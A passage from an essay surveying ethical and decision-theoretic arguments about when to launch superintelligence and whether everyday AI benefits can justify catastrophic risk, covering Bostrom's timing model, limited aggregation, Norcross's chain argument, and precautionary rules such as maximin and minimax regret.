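The argument would still hold if people lived for much less than 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%. A 10% risk of extinction would be worth taking for just under four and a half extra years, and a 1% risk for about five months. If medical progress on that scale is likely with superintelligence and unlikely without it, much smaller gains than Bostrom hopes for can outweigh risks that many people consider outrageous.

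The 97% limit depends on treating every year of life as equally valuable, however distant. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in some of his later models, the limit falls to 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although this is an even bet in the simple model. To allow for this, he uses estimates from health economics to value additional years somewhat less. The best launch dates then move later, but the general pattern stays the same.

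### When to operate

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's timing model lets safety research reduce the probability of catastrophe at a steady rate r, from p₀ now to p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt) after t years. In the meantime people die at the present rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, which drops to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the launch happens at time t, the average person can expect to live another

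E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

years. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The launch date that makes E(t) largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

unless this is zero or negative, in which case it is best to launch immediately. Another way to put it is that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Beyond that point, another year of deaths costs more than another year of safety research gains.

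| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is no progress, waiting achieves nothing. The model therefore has an implication that is hard to accept, which is that if researchers had no idea how to make superintelligence safer, it would be better to launch it immediately at a risk of 95% than to wait.

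Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to launch, and slows down again after they solve the easier problems. A pause is most valuable while the research is moving faster. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely.

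He leaves out future generations and stranger possibilities, such as the world being a simulation, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date as the model supposes, and a badly designed pause might push research into secret or military programmes or become a permanent ban. The version on his website, however, calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The version on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, calls this "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

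### Whose interests count

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each living person, and the loss of all later generations does not count. This surprised Häggström, because Bostrom's earlier papers helped to persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. Häggström calls the restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one perspective.

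In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to work out each part's implications separately. Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of its own immortality, and that societies fortunately do not make decisions this way. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

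Habryka's distinction matters because even slight concern for future people changes the result considerably. Another commenter reran the timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to improve the chances of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk would be about 6% after 11 years, compared with 19% after 8 months, and the people who had waited would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

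Living people also care about more than their own survival. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the same discussion that they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that a patient can use an analysis of the risks without being bound by it. His point about parents works fairly well for family feeling, since people care about their parents as well as their children. It does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom conceded needs a separate analysis that he has put off. Häggström adds that the paper does not address whether anyone would have to consent.

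Another objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model would then equally favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. The first point is fair, but he invited the misunderstanding by titling his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

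### Whether the extra years would arrive

Bostrom's paper describes 1,400 years as a conservative figure. When commenters called it arbitrary, he agreed he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. The more important assumption is that a launch that doesn't kill everyone will bring long life to everyone. If such a launch had only a 10% chance of doing so, and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. The limit would be 25% with a 1% chance and about 3% with a 0.1% chance.

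So the argument can hold even if the medicine is quite doubtful, at least if every year counts equally. It is weaker if outcomes worse than death are possible. One LessWrong commenter worried that the people who control a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model doesn't include this possibility, because its worst outcome is that everyone dies.

People might also not want the extra centuries on these terms. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and think the question absurd, but he cites no survey. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people value staying alive even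 in poor health, but much weaker evidence that they would risk everyone's life to live longer.

### Longer life without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several LessWrong commenters suggested alternatives, including medical research on ageing, narrower AI tools, and cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. One complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely ordinary biotechnology is to greatly extend life in the next few decades.

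In one of Bostrom's cases, a system is ready now and has a 50% chance of causing extinction. The best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 without a launch, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. Bostrom doesn't say how likely such a fall is, but that matters to the decision, just as a patient deciding about surgery would want to know whether a safer drug was on the way.

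In his replies, Bostrom accepted that progress on cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He doubted that many people would choose cryonics, and noted that progress against ageing has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also worried that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a long delay. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would support developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

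## The view that amusement can never outweigh deaths

Norcross, Jones and Bostrom disagree about much, but all three combine gains and losses to different people. Philosophers call this aggregation when it means adding up benefits or harms so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. Some philosophers reject aggregation when amusement is weighed against a death, because they think no number of amused people would be enough to outweigh it. To keep the question simple, they mostly discuss cases in which everyone knows exactly what will happen.

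### The transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a technician's arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a huge audience is watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting would not make the injury worse. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching.

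Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people share this reaction, though he could picture some of Harvard's philosophers rescuing the technician immediately. One of his readers thought the case proved little about aggregation, because the technician needs rescuing from a harm while the viewers would only miss a benefit, but admitted that few people think preventing harm always comes first.

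Scanlon's own explanation comes from his moral theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people must object on their own behalf and cannot pool their complaints, so the rescuers must compare claims one person at a time. The technician's complaint about an hour of agony is stronger than even the keenest fan's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football. Another million viewers would not include anyone with a much stronger complaint than that fan's, so the technician has the strongest claim however large the audience is.

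Contractualists think this respects what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. The technician gets no such benefit from the football fans' enjoyment.

Comparing claims one by one works badly when the claims are equally or almost equally strong. Suppose the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. All six have the same complaint about being left to die, so it seems the lifeguard might as well toss a coin, but most people think she should save the five. The result is even harder to accept in the philosopher Derek Parfit's example, where either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day.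 Comparing claims one by one would mean letting the million suffer, because the single person's complaint is stronger than any of theirs by one day.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says he was wrong to bar aggregation altogether. He now thinks that anyone who wants to reject a principle has to consider everybody it affects. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves four claims unopposed, so the lifeguard should go to the five.

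Scanlon argues that counting everybody does not let the football fans' combined enjoyment outweigh the technician's pain, because reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The size of the audience is relevant when the station schedules routine maintenance, which engineers should do when few people are watching, but not when a man is in agony. Even if the company promised viewers an uninterrupted match and took their money for it, Scanlon thinks the technician's pain cancels that obligation, so there is nothing to add up.

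He admits that he has no general account of relevance, and that whether an interest is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question". This is a large concession, because he wanted contractualism to explain people's moral judgements, and here it depends on one.

### Limited aggregation

Scanlon took the idea of relevance from Frances Kamm, who wrote about "irrelevant utilities" in the 1990s. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) developed it into a principle. They share the view, called limited aggregation, that many smaller claims can outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it.

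In Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Decision-makers should ignore irrelevant claims and choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, applies this to a health service that can save one young adult from dying of appendicitis. He thinks the service should prevent paraplegia instead if the same money would spare enough other young adults from it. But he thinks it should save the life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache for a day.

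He reports a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, in which 64% gave the same two answers. Another 31% thought that no number of headaches or cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death. Only about 5% thought that enough headaches could. People interested in the question were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

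Voorhoeve tests whether a smaller claim is relevant by imagining being the person who has it. People are morally permitted to favour themselves over strangers, but only up to a point. A person's claim is relevant if he could permissibly meet his own need instead of the stranger's. For example, a man could permissibly prevent his own paraplegia instead of curing a stranger's fatal illness, but he could not cure his own headache and let the stranger die.

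Critics complain that Voorhoeve designed the test to produce the answers he wants. He replies that philosophers always adjust principles and judgements to fit each other. He adds that the test has its own rationale, because each person with a headache, if decent, would agree that the dying person should come first.

Oregon officials faced a similar choice in 1990, when they ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and the public was outraged. Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems everywhere spend money on minor ailments that they could spend on saving lives, and few people protest. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments occasionally turn into serious ones. He also thinks taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a service that treats minor ailments, in which case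 treating them takes no money away from dying patients.

### Saved minutes against lives

Most everyday goods fail Voorhoeve's test. Nobody may let a stranger drown to finish an email five minutes sooner or to see the end of a funny video. If a product saved a billion people five minutes each and was certain to kill one person, it would save more than 9,500 years in total, but under limited aggregation none of that time would count against the death. Voorhoeve discusses only harms with natural causes, and a company whose own product caused the death would presumably have an even weaker case.

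The test is harder to apply to benefits that accumulate within one life. An hour saved every week for 40 years is 2,080 hours, or 130 days of waking time. Scanlon's principle of rescue requires people to prevent something very bad if the sacrifice is slight or even moderate. Giving up that much free time may be more than a moderate sacrifice, so a lifetime of convenience might be relevant when weighed against a death, even though a single day of it is not.

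Some people also get far more from AI than others. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, one user in eight refused $500 to go a month without AI, a rate of $6,000 a year. Someone could probably justify keeping a benefit of that size for life rather than saving a stranger. Amusement probably explains little of that benefit, since people who used AI to make images did not value AI significantly more. Limited aggregation is therefore a much stronger objection to counting the entertainment than to counting everything people do with AI.

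### From headaches to death

Norcross's *Comparing Harms* contains the main argument against this view. Few people dispute its first step, that one sprained ankle is worse than one mild headache but less bad than mild headaches for billions of people. In the same way, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough broken ankles are worse than one still more serious injury. The chain eventually reaches some terrible mutilation, and enough people suffering that would be worse than one person dying.

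If a thousand people were enough at every step, a short version of the chain would be:

| Outcome | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| 1 death | |
| 1,000 mutilations | Worse |
| 1 million broken ankles | Worse |
| 1 billion sprained ankles | Worse |
| 1 trillion mild headaches | Worse |

"Worse than" seems to be transitive, so if the sprained ankles are worse than the broken ones, and the headaches are worse than the sprained ankles, the headaches must be worse than the broken ankles. By the same reasoning, a trillion mild headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who thinks the steps are too large can add injuries in between or multiply by more than a thousand, which increases the final number of headaches but doesn't change the conclusion.

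The argument concerns only which outcome is worse. Someone could accept it and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent headaches. But anyone who thinks a death is worse than any number of headaches has to find a mistake in it.

### Accepting the conclusion

Norcross thinks there is no mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion about a puzzle he posed in 2007, known as "torture versus dust specks". Either one person is tortured for fifty years, or an enormous number of people each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in one eye, with no further effects. The number is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky would choose the torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends that choice in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, and quotes Emile Torres criticising Yudkowsky for it.

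The same kind of chain leads from the torture towards the specks. Suppose each step makes the torture one second shorter but inflicts it on ten times as many people. Each step seems to make things worse. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so the number of victims grows to a 1 followed by about 1.6 billion zeros, each of whom suffers for only a moment. A tower of four threes is already larger than that number.

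A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* objected that specks in a trillion different eyes are a trillion separate events, and that no single mind suffers the total. This is true, but no single person suffers the total when five people drown either, and five drownings still seem worse than one. The objection implies that a lifeguard who could save either five people or one should decide by tossing a coin.

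People who accept the conclusion have to leave the technician in the transmitter room if the audience is large enough. *The lightcone solution to the transmitter room problem* contains a dispute about whether an audience that large could physically exist. One participant replied that basic moral rules should also hold in worlds where it could. Even if no broadcaster will ever face the choice, it is uncomfortable to think that rescuing the technician is right only because the audience is too small.

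### Denying a step

Someone who denies a step has to name a harm so bad that no number of slightly lesser harms could be worse. Death is the obvious candidate, and the 31% in Voorhoeve's survey who would always save the life seem to agree. Norcross replies that it would then be better for every sentient being in the universe to suffer severe mutilation than for one person to die. Denying a later step is no easier, because some injury short of death would then have to be worse than any number of slightly milder injuries.

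The break might span a stretch of the chain where neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good. Norcross considers a related proposal, that a death and a vast number of headaches cannot be compared. He points out that this may not protect the person whose death would end the headaches, because if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, killing that person would be permissible.

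### Denying transitivity

Larry Temkin gives up transitivity instead, using an example devised by Stuart Rachels. Their chain takes place inside one very long life, so comparing claims person by person doesn't help. The life includes two years of excruciating torture. Four years of slightly milder torture would be worse, and eight years of still milder pain would be worse than that. After 24 doublings the pain is only an annoying hangnail, but it lasts for more than 32 million years. Temkin thinks the hangnail is clearly better than the torture, and concludes that "better than" is not transitive.

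Norcross doubts that anyone can judge this comparison, because nobody can imagine 32 million years of anything. In a life that long, two years of torture is proportionate to about two and a half minutes in a life of 80 years. Temkin suggests that 12 steps might be enough, since about a dozen small changes of shade lead from red to violet. The hangnail would then last only 8,192 years. Norcross answers that no colour is worse than another, so the number of steps between red and violet is no evidence of the number between torture and a hangnail.

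He also describes a problem that giving up transitivity would cause. In his example, a runaway trolley with three cars is heading for a fork with three tracks. If any car takes the left track, one person will die. If any takes the middle track, a million people will break their legs, and if any takes the right track, ten billion people will get mild headaches. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each track, which is the worst result. The driver can press a button to send all three cars down the same track.

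Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever button the driver chooses, another would have been better, so a driver with time to reconsider could keep switching until the trolley arrived.

Limited aggregation leads to a similar pattern. Voorhoeve supposes that losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, that preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia outweighs saving one life, and that saving a billion people's fingers outweighs preventing those thousand cases. If a health service can either save the fingers or prevent the paraplegia, it should save the fingers. If saving the one life becomes a third option, it should prevent the paraplegia instead, even though it still won't save the life.

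Voorhoeve defends this with an example. A man who prefers living alone may decline to give his spare room to an asylum seeker. If he has promised the room to a friend, he may no longer leave it empty, but he may give it to the asylum seeker and apologise to the friend. The promise changes what he may do even if he breaks it, so the pattern is not always irrational. It is less clear that a dying person's claim works like a promise, because the discovery makes a billion people lose their fingers and does nothing for the person dying.

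The philosopher Patrick Tomlin has argued that limited aggregation also breaks other plausible rules of consistency. Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin in *The relevance view*. The dispute matters in practice because decisions about technology seldom have only two options. A government that can allow, restrict or delay a product needs a principle that still works with three options.

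### Superior goods and small chances

Some people deny a step because they think life is a superior kind of good, meaning that some amount of it is worth more than any amount of certain other goods. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that people who knew the higher pleasures would not give them up for any quantity of the lower ones. Tyler Cowen considered whether one person's terrible death could be worth shortening billions of headaches by a second. According to a reply on Marginal Revolution, which itself answered yes, he avoided a straight answer and appealed partly to "quasi-lexical values". "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

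A lexical ranking that always puts life first is hard to sustain when a choice involves a small chance of death, because even the tiniest chance of losing a life then matters more than any number of headaches. Nobody could justify driving to a chemist for aspirin. Almost everything people do slightly changes somebody's chance of dying, so headaches would hardly ever affect a decision. A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* gave an extreme example, asking whether anyone would choose ten years of annoying pain over a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of excruciating pain lasting a tenth of a second.

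A less rigid approach is to cap how bad headaches can be in total. Suppose that any number of headaches together could never be more than a thousandth as bad as a death. Headaches could then never outweigh a certain death, but enough of them would outweigh a 1-in-2,000 chance of death.

Small risks of death add up when people accept them repeatedly. If they accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of a death on 10,000 separate occasions, they should expect about five deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is below 1%. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they still trade lives for relief from headaches. Ignoring every probability below some cut-off has the same result. In Norcross's example, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk, so the expected number of deaths is five.

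The ceiling is also hard to justify. Jones's ceiling on the value of consumption reflects a limit on how much one person can enjoy, but a headache doesn't hurt any less because a billion other people have one too.

### If extinction were certain

Arguments for aggregation rely on there being many beneficiaries for each victim. In Scanlon's example, one technician's pain is weighed against the enjoyment of a World Cup audience. In Yudkowsky's, one person's torture is weighed against dust specks in the eyes of more people than the universe could hold. Extinction also kills the beneficiaries, so there could be at most one beneficiary for each death, not counting people who enjoyed AI but died of something else first.

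If an AI system were certain to make life more convenient for a while and then kill everyone, limited aggregation would imply that releasing it is wrong, but so would almost any other view. If the convenience is worth $137 a year to the median user and a life is worth $10 million, the convenience would have to last about 73,000 years to make up for one user's death. People who never used AI would die without having benefited from it. Norcross could oppose the release without giving up any of his arguments.

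The two views give different answers about a disaster that kills some people while the survivors still enjoy the product. At $10 million a life, the $183 billion a year that Americans get from generative AI would balance 18,300 deaths a year. The $10 million figure applies to small risks, not certain deaths, but anyone who thinks enough convenience can outweigh a death has to accept some number of this kind. On limited aggregation, if the benefits were only saved minutes and amusement, each too small to be relevant when a life is at stake, they could not justify even one death.

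## The view that unknown probabilities call for caution

Nobody knows how likely an advanced AI system is to cause a catastrophe, whereas Scanlon's rescuers know that the technician is in agony and Norcross's drivers know roughly how many people die on the roads. Some philosophers and economists think that not knowing the probability is itself a reason to hold back, if the possible harm is terrible and the possible gain is small. Someone who accepts their argument can still agree with Norcross that enough small benefits outweigh a death.

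### A hundred dollars or a bullet

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A might be the better choice if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, but B looks much wiser if nobody can say what the chance is.

A person who chooses B follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice*, where he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. He thought they should pay most attention to the worst position they might hold.

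Rawls found maximin plausible only under three conditions, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) quotes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, "cares very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner turns these conditions into a principle for public policy and adds that the threat must be realistic.

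AI seems to meet two of the conditions easily, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger and almost everyone would find extinction unacceptable. People disagree about whether it meets another condition, that the threat be realistic. Sunstein sees a puzzle in this condition, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has given it a probability, if only a vague one. Gardiner still needs some such condition, because without it a stranger could extort money by threatening an absurd catastrophe, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

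*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation systems together match those intuitions better.

### What people would give up

Everyday goods matter to this argument because one of its conditions is that people care little about the gains. That could easily be true of a funnier video but would hardly be true of a cancer drug. The median user in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would give up all AI tools for a month for a small sum. That user would lose even less if a company only held back its next model.

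Some users value AI far more, and governments have other things to lose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the costs of error for governments deciding whether to sign a treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction, while wrongly signing could mean losing economic, scientific and medical benefits and falling behind countries that do not sign or comply. Most governments care considerably about those losses.

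How demanding the condition is depends on whether "little" means little in itself or little compared with the possible loss. Gardiner seems to intend the second meaning when he applies his principle to climate change. He grants that stabilising emissions would be expensive, but thinks the world economy could manage the cost, especially given what climate change might do. AI's everyday benefits are certainly little by that standard. If each American life is valued at $10 million, a year of those benefits is worth only about 0.005% as much to Americans as all their lives. But a cure for cancer might then count as little too, and the condition would exclude almost nothing when extinction is at stake.

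Rawls's wording is stricter, since it describes someone who hardly wants the gains. A person who hopes for Bostrom's 1,400 years of life wants that gain very much. On this reading, Gardiner's principle gives a strong argument against risking catastrophe for convenience and amusement, but a weak one against risking it for medicine.

Sunstein worries that the strict reading makes the principle trivial. If removing an unknown danger of catastrophe costs $1, people should obviously pay. Real precautions usually cost much more, and he thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. His objection is weaker where the gains are small. A company racing its competitors might well release a model whose main advantage is nicer pictures, so even an obvious rule against doing so would change the company's behavior.

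Sunstein proposes comparing the payoffs roughly, even without probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban because it rules out any loss, but Sunstein would probably allow the technology if the country could easily absorb a $10 million loss. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he says the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds it attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and people lose little by avoiding that option.

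In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defended precaution on grounds that apply even when the probabilities are known. He observed that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected cost of an action, and that politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Both tendencies would leave society with too little protection.

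### One choice under several rules

Maximin is only one of the rules decision theorists have proposed for unknown probabilities. Suppose a company can release a new AI system or hold it back. Releasing it has a utility of 10 if the system is safe and −1,000,000 if it causes a catastrophe, while holding it back has a utility of 0. Experts agree only that the probability of catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10.

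At the low end of this range, the expected value of release is about 10 − 1 = 9, so the company should go ahead. At the high end it is 9 − 100,000 = −99,991, so the company should hold back. The break-even probability, about 1 in 100,000, is well inside the range, so the company cannot decide by expected value alone.

Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nearly all decision theorists agree people should discard an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. That rule does not help here, because each option is better in one case. Beyond this step, they write, there are reasonable ways to choose but no best one.

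The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities. This is less extreme than maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes alone, however unlikely those outcomes are.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, illustrate it with a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat the patient aggressively, without knowing the probability of disease. Under this rule, the doctor should treat if the midpoint of the possible range is above the break-even probability, beyond which treatment is worthwhile. For example, if the break-even probability is 20% and the probability of disease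 could be anything from 5% to 45%, the midpoint is 25%, so the doctor should treat.

Another rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst results. The weight on the best result represents how optimistic the chooser is. The table uses equal weights.

| Rule | Release | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 1 in a million | 9 | 0 | Release |
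| Expected value at 1 in 10 | −99,991 | 0 | Hold back |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000,000 | 0 | Hold back |
| Worst-case expected value | −99,991 | 0 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 99,991 | 9 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz's rule, applied to expected values | −49,991 | 0 | Hold back |

Hurwicz's rule would favour release only if the company put more than 99.99% of the weight on the best case.

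In robust decision-making, a method developed largely at RAND, analysts test each option in many scenarios and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than producing a single score. Holding back does at most about 9 units worse than release. Release does better only when the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, and can otherwise do almost 100,000 units worse. So holding back is the more robust choice, although an analyst would probably look for a third option, such as a limited trial.

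The rules agree mainly because the possible loss is 100,000 times the possible gain. Someone who rejects special rules for unknown probabilities would usually reach the same answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is either 1 in a million or 1 in 10. Release has a positive expected value only if the forecaster gives the higher figure less than about a 1-in-11,000 chance of being right, and few people could honestly be that sure it is wrong.

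The choice of range matters more than the choice of rule. If everyone agreed that the probability was at most 1 in a million, every rule in the table except maximin would favour release.

### Crossing the street

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that people who followed maximin could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. His objection is a good reason not to use maximin for everything, but it does not count against Gardiner's principle, because people have plenty of evidence about traffic and usually care about getting to the other side.

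Other economists have complained that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. Sunstein gives an example that makes the complaint look reasonable. One option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and well-being and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd.

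Sunstein replies that the example includes the probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. He accepts that this reply is weaker when people know the approximate odds. If they know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still ignores how small it is. His example of a range so wide that people know almost nothing is 1% to 99%, which is also Geoffrey Hinton's range for AI taking control. But with the payoffs in the table, nobody would need a special rule even for that range, because its lowest value, 1%, is 1,000 times the break-even probability.

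Milton Friedman denied that unknown probabilities are a separate problem. He thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this does not make the numbers a sound basis for a decision. He sees no grounds for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

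Maximin works less well when a society faces many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society with up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and up to a thousand other hazards that are extremely bad and in some cases 90% likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely hazards. Gardiner can answer that such expensive precautions don't meet his condition about the gains. But then officials cannot apply the principle to AI without asking what else the money and effort could do.

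*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes, than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. If that is right, learning the exact odds of an AI catastrophe would not by itself remove the case for caution. Someone might reasonably refuse a known 1-in-100,000 risk of extinction even if the expected gains slightly exceeded the expected losses.

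### When holding back is also dangerous

The table assumes that holding back is perfectly safe. In *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle often forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples is arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit might have allowed more than 100 deaths a year, but strict regulation can also be dangerous. If it is, a principle that forbids dangerous options would forbid both regulating and not regulating.

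The same thing happens in the table if holding back carries the same range of catastrophic risk as release. Both options then have a worst outcome of −1,000,000, so maximin ranks them equally. The worst-case expected value of holding back is −100,000, slightly worse than the −99,991 for release, because release brings some benefit if nothing goes wrong. Minimax regret also favours release by a small margin, so rules that strongly supported caution no longer support it.

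Bostrom thinks this is closer to the real situation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he denies that anyone can choose a "risk-free baseline". Besides the ordinary deaths that his surgery comparison refers to, humanity faces other existential risks, which he expects to grow as new technologies appear. An AI that did what people wanted might help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. He suggests that someone could reverse the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

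This reply mixes two kinds of loss. If the worst outcome is that everyone now alive dies, it is possible under both release and holding back, since without new medicine they will all die anyway. If the worst outcome is the end of humanity, ordinary deaths do not bring it about, because later generations survive. Holding back is then as risky as release only if the other existential risks are about as large as the risk from AI, which Bostrom would need to show.

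The case for caution depends on having a safer option, but when the benefits are only everyday goods, a tiny difference in safety is enough. In the example, if holding back had a highest possible risk of 9.99% instead of 10%, its worst-case expected value would be −99,900, and the rule would again favour holding back. Maximin cannot take such a difference into account, which is a good reason to prefer worst-case expected value.

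People may also worry about dangers that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski account for such dangers by adding an unlisted scenario and setting limits on how the options might compare in it. They give each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how seriously the decision-maker takes it. The weights need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities.

Suppose release is better by 10 in the only listed scenario, which has a weight of 1. The unlisted scenario has a weight of 0.01, and release could be anything from equally good to 1,000,000 worse there. The largest weighted regret is then 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 for release and 10 for holding back, so minimax regret favours caution. But if holding back could also be 1,000,000 worse than release there, both regrets are 10,000 and the rule no longer favours either option.

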